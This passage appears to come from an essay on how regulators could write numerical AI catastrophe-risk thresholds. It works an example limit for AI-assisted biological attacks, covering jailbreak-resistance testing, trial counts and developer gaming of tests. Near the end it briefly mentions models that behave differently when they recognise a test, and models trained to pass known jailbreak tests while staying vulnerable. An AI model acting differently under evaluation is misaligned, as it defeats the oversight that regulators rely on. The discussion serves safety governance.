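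A second argument with different assumptions can lower this floor. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 10 million. A developer can also reduce the risk that remains if the calculation is wrong, for example by keeping an agent away from systems where it could do serious damage.

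### Averaging estimates on different scales

Jackson and colleagues recommend running several risk models and combining the results, as climate scientists and weather forecasters do. Weather forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but AI risk models have no track record to weight them by. A regulator may therefore have to take an unweighted average, and the result depends on the scale used for averaging.

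Suppose one expert puts a yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in a million:

| Scale | Average | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5% | About 1 in 200 |
| Nines | (2 + 6)/2 = 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Log-odds | (1.996 + 6.000)/2 = 3.998 | About 1 in 9,950 |

The results differ by a factor of 50. Averaging the probabilities is correct if one of the two experts is right and each is equally likely to be. The same reasoning applies to a calculation that may be wrong. Averaging the nines makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

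Averaging probabilities can give one pessimistic expert almost all the influence. If nine experts say 1 in a million and one says 1 in 100, the average probability is about 1 in 1,000, while the average in nines is 5.6, or about 1 in 400,000. But averaging nines gives optimists more influence. If the more optimistic of the two original experts changed the estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a trillion, the average probability would stay at about 1 in 200, while the average in nines would go from 4 (1 in 10,000) to 7 (1 in 10 million). If any expert called the harm impossible, the average in nines would be infinite.

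If the limit were 1 in 1,000 a year, averaging the two original estimates as probabilities would put the system over the limit, while averaging them as nines would put it well within. A developer who could choose the scale after seeing the estimates could therefore determine whether the system met the limit.

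## How to write a threshold, with a worked example

A regulator can stop developers from picking a convenient scale by fixing the scale, the method of averaging and the required evidence before it receives any estimates. The steps below do this for an invented case in which a regulator wants to limit the risk of a mass-casualty event caused by AI to 1 in 10,000 a year. It is drafting the clause that covers one developer's models and one hazard, biological weapons.

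### 1. Name the harm and its severity

"Mass-casualty event" needs a definition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use the same cut-offs for casualties and damage. The example uses only the casualty cut-off, so it counts a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in a single incident.

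Without the words "single incident", a threshold meant to limit catastrophes could end up limiting ordinary crime. Anterola and colleagues estimate, as an illustration, that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of cyber damage a year. But 73% of that comes from phishing and other common attacks, each far too small to count under SB 53, so they use the law's $1 billion figure only as a rough reference point.

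### 2. Fix the exposure unit

The threshold in the example applies to the total risk per calendar year from all the developer's models, for harm anywhere in the world. A limit per model would let the developer add up to the same amount of risk again with every release.

Koessler and colleagues point out that a shorter period needs a stricter limit, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 120,000 a month. To cover weapons that take several years to develop, the clause can count an attack towards the year in which the model helped, even if the attack comes later.

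### 3. Choose an absolute, relative or marginal limit

The example limits the added risk in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. A limit on the total risk of biological attacks would not work here. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That is already 30 times the limit, although it covers a somewhat different set of events. A limit on the relative increase in risk would allow the largest absolute increases where the danger is already greatest.

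On a logarithmic scale, the clause has to refer to the added probability itself. If the risk rises from 0.3% to 0.4%, the added risk is 0.1%, or three nines. The total risk falls from 2.52 nines to 2.40, but a limit on that change would again be a relative limit.

The baseline can also create a loophole. Koessler and colleagues suggest the legal "but for" test, which counts a harm against a model only if the harm would not have happened without it. If an attacker could have switched to a rival's equally helpful model, the attack would not count against any developer's limit. The example therefore compares the risk with the risk in a world without general-purpose AI, and counts each attack against every developer whose model the attacker used.

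### 4. Share the budget

The invented regulator covers five developers and four hazards: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The list is close to the one in xAI's current framework, which groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. That makes 20 pairs of developer and hazard. Equal shares, like those British regulators gave Concorde's failure conditions, come to

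1/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/200,000 a year

The number of developers may grow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. If each of them could add a risk of 1 in 200,000 for each hazard, the total would be 2.4 times the limit. The clause has to specify whether a new developer's share comes from reducing everyone else's or from a reserve.

A regulator could instead give each developer a single limit of 1 in 50,000 for all four hazards combined. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators did this for American rocket launches, replacing separate limits of 30 in 1 million for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 100 in 1 million. A combined limit lets a developer accept more risk from one hazard if it reduces the risk from another. But Ziosi and colleagues find no settled way to add up AI hazards, partly because some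 are much harder to quantify than others. A developer could claim that the risk from its least measurable hazard was close to zero and use the spare allowance for the other hazards, so the example keeps a separate limit for each.

### 5. State the number

The same limit can be written in four ways, and each invites a different mistake:

| Scale | Limit for the year | Likely mistake | Effect of the mistake |
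|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | At most 0.0005% | Writing 0.005% | Permits 10 times the risk |
| Log-odds | At least 5.30 in base-10 log-odds of safety | Leaving out the base, so that a reader assumes natural logarithms | Permits about 1,000 times the risk |
| Nines | At least 5.30 nines | Rounding to "five nines" | Permits twice the risk |
| Frequency | At most 5 in 1 million (1 in 200,000) | Leaving out "a year", so that a reader assumes "per attempt" | Five times too strict, at the 0.2 attempts a year assumed below |

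A drafter can also get the sign of a log-odds threshold wrong. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives log-odds of failure, so this limit is "at most −5.30". If a drafter copied the negative number into a clause requiring the log-odds of safety to be "at least −5.30", the clause would permit a 99.9995% chance of disaster.

The example uses the frequency as the legal limit and prints the number of nines beside it. If someone misplaces a zero, the two won't match, so the error can be caught.

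### 6. State the confidence and evidence required

Like SaferAI, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by their chance of success and the harm per success. The example has already fixed the severity, so only the attempts and their chance of success remain. Suppose analysts expect 0.2 attempts a year, or one every five years, that would succeed unless the developer's safeguards stopped them. The safeguards may then fail in at most

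(1/200,000) / 0.2 = 1/40,000 attempts

This is 4.6 nines. By the rule of three, showing this reliability with 95% confidence takes about 120,000 representative trials without a failure. If the test allowed one failure, it would take about 190,000 trials.

A safeguard failure rate of 5% would be 2,000 times the limit. xAI once accepted that rate for restricted test questions, although a single question is not a whole attempt. At 0.2 attempts a year, this pair alone would carry a risk of 1% a year, which is 100 times the limit for all 20 pairs combined.

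Experts do not expect safeguards to come close to 4.6 nines. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median forecast of annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.25%, then fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The safeguards reduced the added risk from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, or by about one nine. If these forecasts are right, a developer could not release such a model publicly and meet the example's limit. The regulator would have to restrict access to the model or openly accept more risk.

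Each trial has to represent a whole attempt. If an attacker sends 100 different prompts and needs only one dangerous answer, the safeguards can fail on no more than about 1 in 4 million prompts. The clause also has to specify the attackers' skill and resources. In hacking tests that Anterola and colleagues cite, giving AI agents ten times as much text to work with improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Only automated attackers could run 120,000 attempts, so the regulator would need evidence that these attackers are as good as skilled people.

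Anterola and colleagues recommend fixing the number of trials in advance, because 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Their proposed rule requires stronger safeguards when the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate in a hacking test is above zero. This is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the result, but the rule needs correcting because, with the statistical method they specify, a single success always puts the lower bound above zero.

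No number of trials can check the estimate of 0.2 attempts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how uncertain such estimates are. Righetti multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. If AI coached lone attackers in laboratory work and planning, his central estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range around the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%.

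The top of that range is 13 times the central estimate. If the number of attempts in the example could also be 13 times higher, the safeguards would have to fail in no more than 1 in 520,000 attempts, and the test would need about 1.6 million trials. The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin for such uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. The clause should therefore specify which end of the range to use. It should also specify how to combine experts' estimates, in this case by averaging the probabilities.

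### 7. Set a trigger for investigation after release

A developer at the limit would be responsible for one attack every 200,000 years on average, so the regulator can't wait for attacks to find out whether the safeguards work. It can send disguised test attempts instead. With 1,000 attempts a month, a developer at the limit would fail about once every 40 months, while one whose safeguards fail 5% of the time would fail about 50 times a month. A single confirmed failure can therefore start an investigation without causing many false alarms. The regulator knows how many tests it ran, so it doesn't need the signal statistics drug regulators use.

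New information about the danger should also reopen the assessment. OpenAI's o3 model had matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test by April 2025, although most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI would not do so until after 2030. An estimate of 0.2 attempts based on that forecast would have been out of date almost at once, so the clause should give each estimate an expiry date.

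### 8. Add a plain-language version

The full clause could read:

> The probability that help given by the developer's models in any calendar year leads to a qualifying biological attack must not exceed 5 in 1 million (5.30 nines). An attack qualifies if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in a single incident and would not have happened without general-purpose AI. The developer must show with 95% confidence, in tests the regulator has approved in advance, that its safeguards fail in no more than 25 in 1 million attempts. The regulator will set the expected number of attempts and revise both limits if that number changes. One confirmed failure after release will start an investigation.

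The public version could read: "Each year, one company's AI may add no more than 5 chances in a million of a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The limit for all companies and all four dangers together is 100 chances in a million." Both limits use the same denominator, so readers can see that the second is 20 times the first. The regulator should test this wording on members of the public before publishing it, and state that the legal clause applies if the two versions differ.

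### Lower estimates instead of lower risk

A developer that supplied its own estimate of attempts could benefit from making it artificially low, as Koessler and colleagues warn. If it lowered the estimate in this example from 0.2 to 0.02, its safeguards could fail in 1 in 4,000 attempts instead of 1 in 40,000 and still meet the threshold. The test would then need only 12,000 trials, even though the real danger had not changed.

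Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring developers to use more varied and external assessors. The example goes further, because the regulator estimates the number of attempts and the developer has to measure only how often its safeguards fail.

A developer can also game the trials by repeating them and publishing only a passing result. If its safeguards fail exactly 1 in 40,000 times, it has a 5% chance of passing the 120,000-trial test by luck, and a 64% chance of passing at least once if it runs the test 20 times. The regulator can prevent this by registering every test before it starts and publishing all the results. This doesn't stop a government that wants a model released from lowering its own estimate, but publishing the estimate along with any dissenting views would make that easier to notice.

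### A political choice in mathematical form

*The Threshold Problem* (Freese, 2026) objects that thresholds make a political decision look technical. Someone has to decide who gets the benefit of AI and who bears the damage if the decision is wrong, and that person may have billions invested in continuing.

In the example, the arithmetic shows how to divide a risk of 1 in 10,000 but gives no reason to accept it. Dividing the risk equally is also a political choice, because a small company gets the same allowance as one with a billion users.

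However, developers would still decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, even if the threshold had no number, and readers learn less about that decision from the word "acceptable" than from "5 in 1 million". A better remedy is to have someone other than the developers decide. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the FAA sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, not the manufacturers. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want government, academia and civil society to set AI thresholds, and point out that food and drug companies are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. The regulator could publish its reasons for choosing 1 in 10,000 and consult the public, as American nuclear regulators did.

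A precise limit can also make the evidence look better than it is. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons and found the evidence insufficient. Regulators can set an exact limit because they are choosing it, but the estimate they compare with it can't be more precise than the evidence. If the range of estimates runs from well below 5 in 1 million to well above it, the regulator should report that the developer has not shown compliance, instead of publishing a midpoint that falls below the limit.

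### When the limit becomes the target

A developer can pass a test without becoming safer. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that, under xAI's old limits, "compliance provides little evidence of safety". In the example, a developer could train its model to refuse the known test attempts while leaving it vulnerable to new ones. The regulator can make this harder by keeping the test attempts secret and replacing them often.

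The limit could also lead developers to weaken good safeguards. A developer whose safeguards fail once in a million attempts could save money by letting the failure rate rise to 1 in 40,000. Britain's nuclear regulators address this by requiring operators to keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable, and an AI regulator could add the same duty to the clause. Anterola and colleagues propose thresholds as a minimum standard that developers may exceed.

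They also note that nobody can yet enforce a limit shared by all developers. California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. The clause in the example would therefore need a new law empowering a regulator to inspect safeguards and block releases.

### General caution or a limit fixed in advance

Zamalloa-Chion would probably dislike this clause. Zamalloa-Chion's post, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, opposes rules that ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments" and argues that abundant caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates of catastrophic risk. The clause is open to that criticism because it multiplies the result of a test of 120,000 simulated attacks by a guess about how often real ones happen.

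A general duty of caution lets a developer see its risk estimate first and then argue that it has been cautious enough. Koessler and colleagues want limits fixed in advance to prevent this. But someone other than the developer has to set the limit and control any changes to it. The EU's code of practice makes developers define their criteria beforehand, yet CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they choose their own level of acceptable risk. A developer can also rewrite its criteria later, as xAI did when it dropped its 5% limit.

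The two positions overlap. Zamalloa-Chion also relies on other industries' numerical limits, and Koessler and colleagues do not want an unreliable estimate to decide a release by itself.

The number deserves more weight for some hazards than for others. A regulator can at least test how often safeguards against biological weapons fail and check the result against a numerical limit. Nobody has a comparable set of representative trials for loss of control, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so Zamalloa-Chion's objection is stronger there. Until better evidence exists, the regulator could keep the 1 in 200,000 share as a stated goal but base its decisions on restrictions it can inspect, such as which systems an agent may control.
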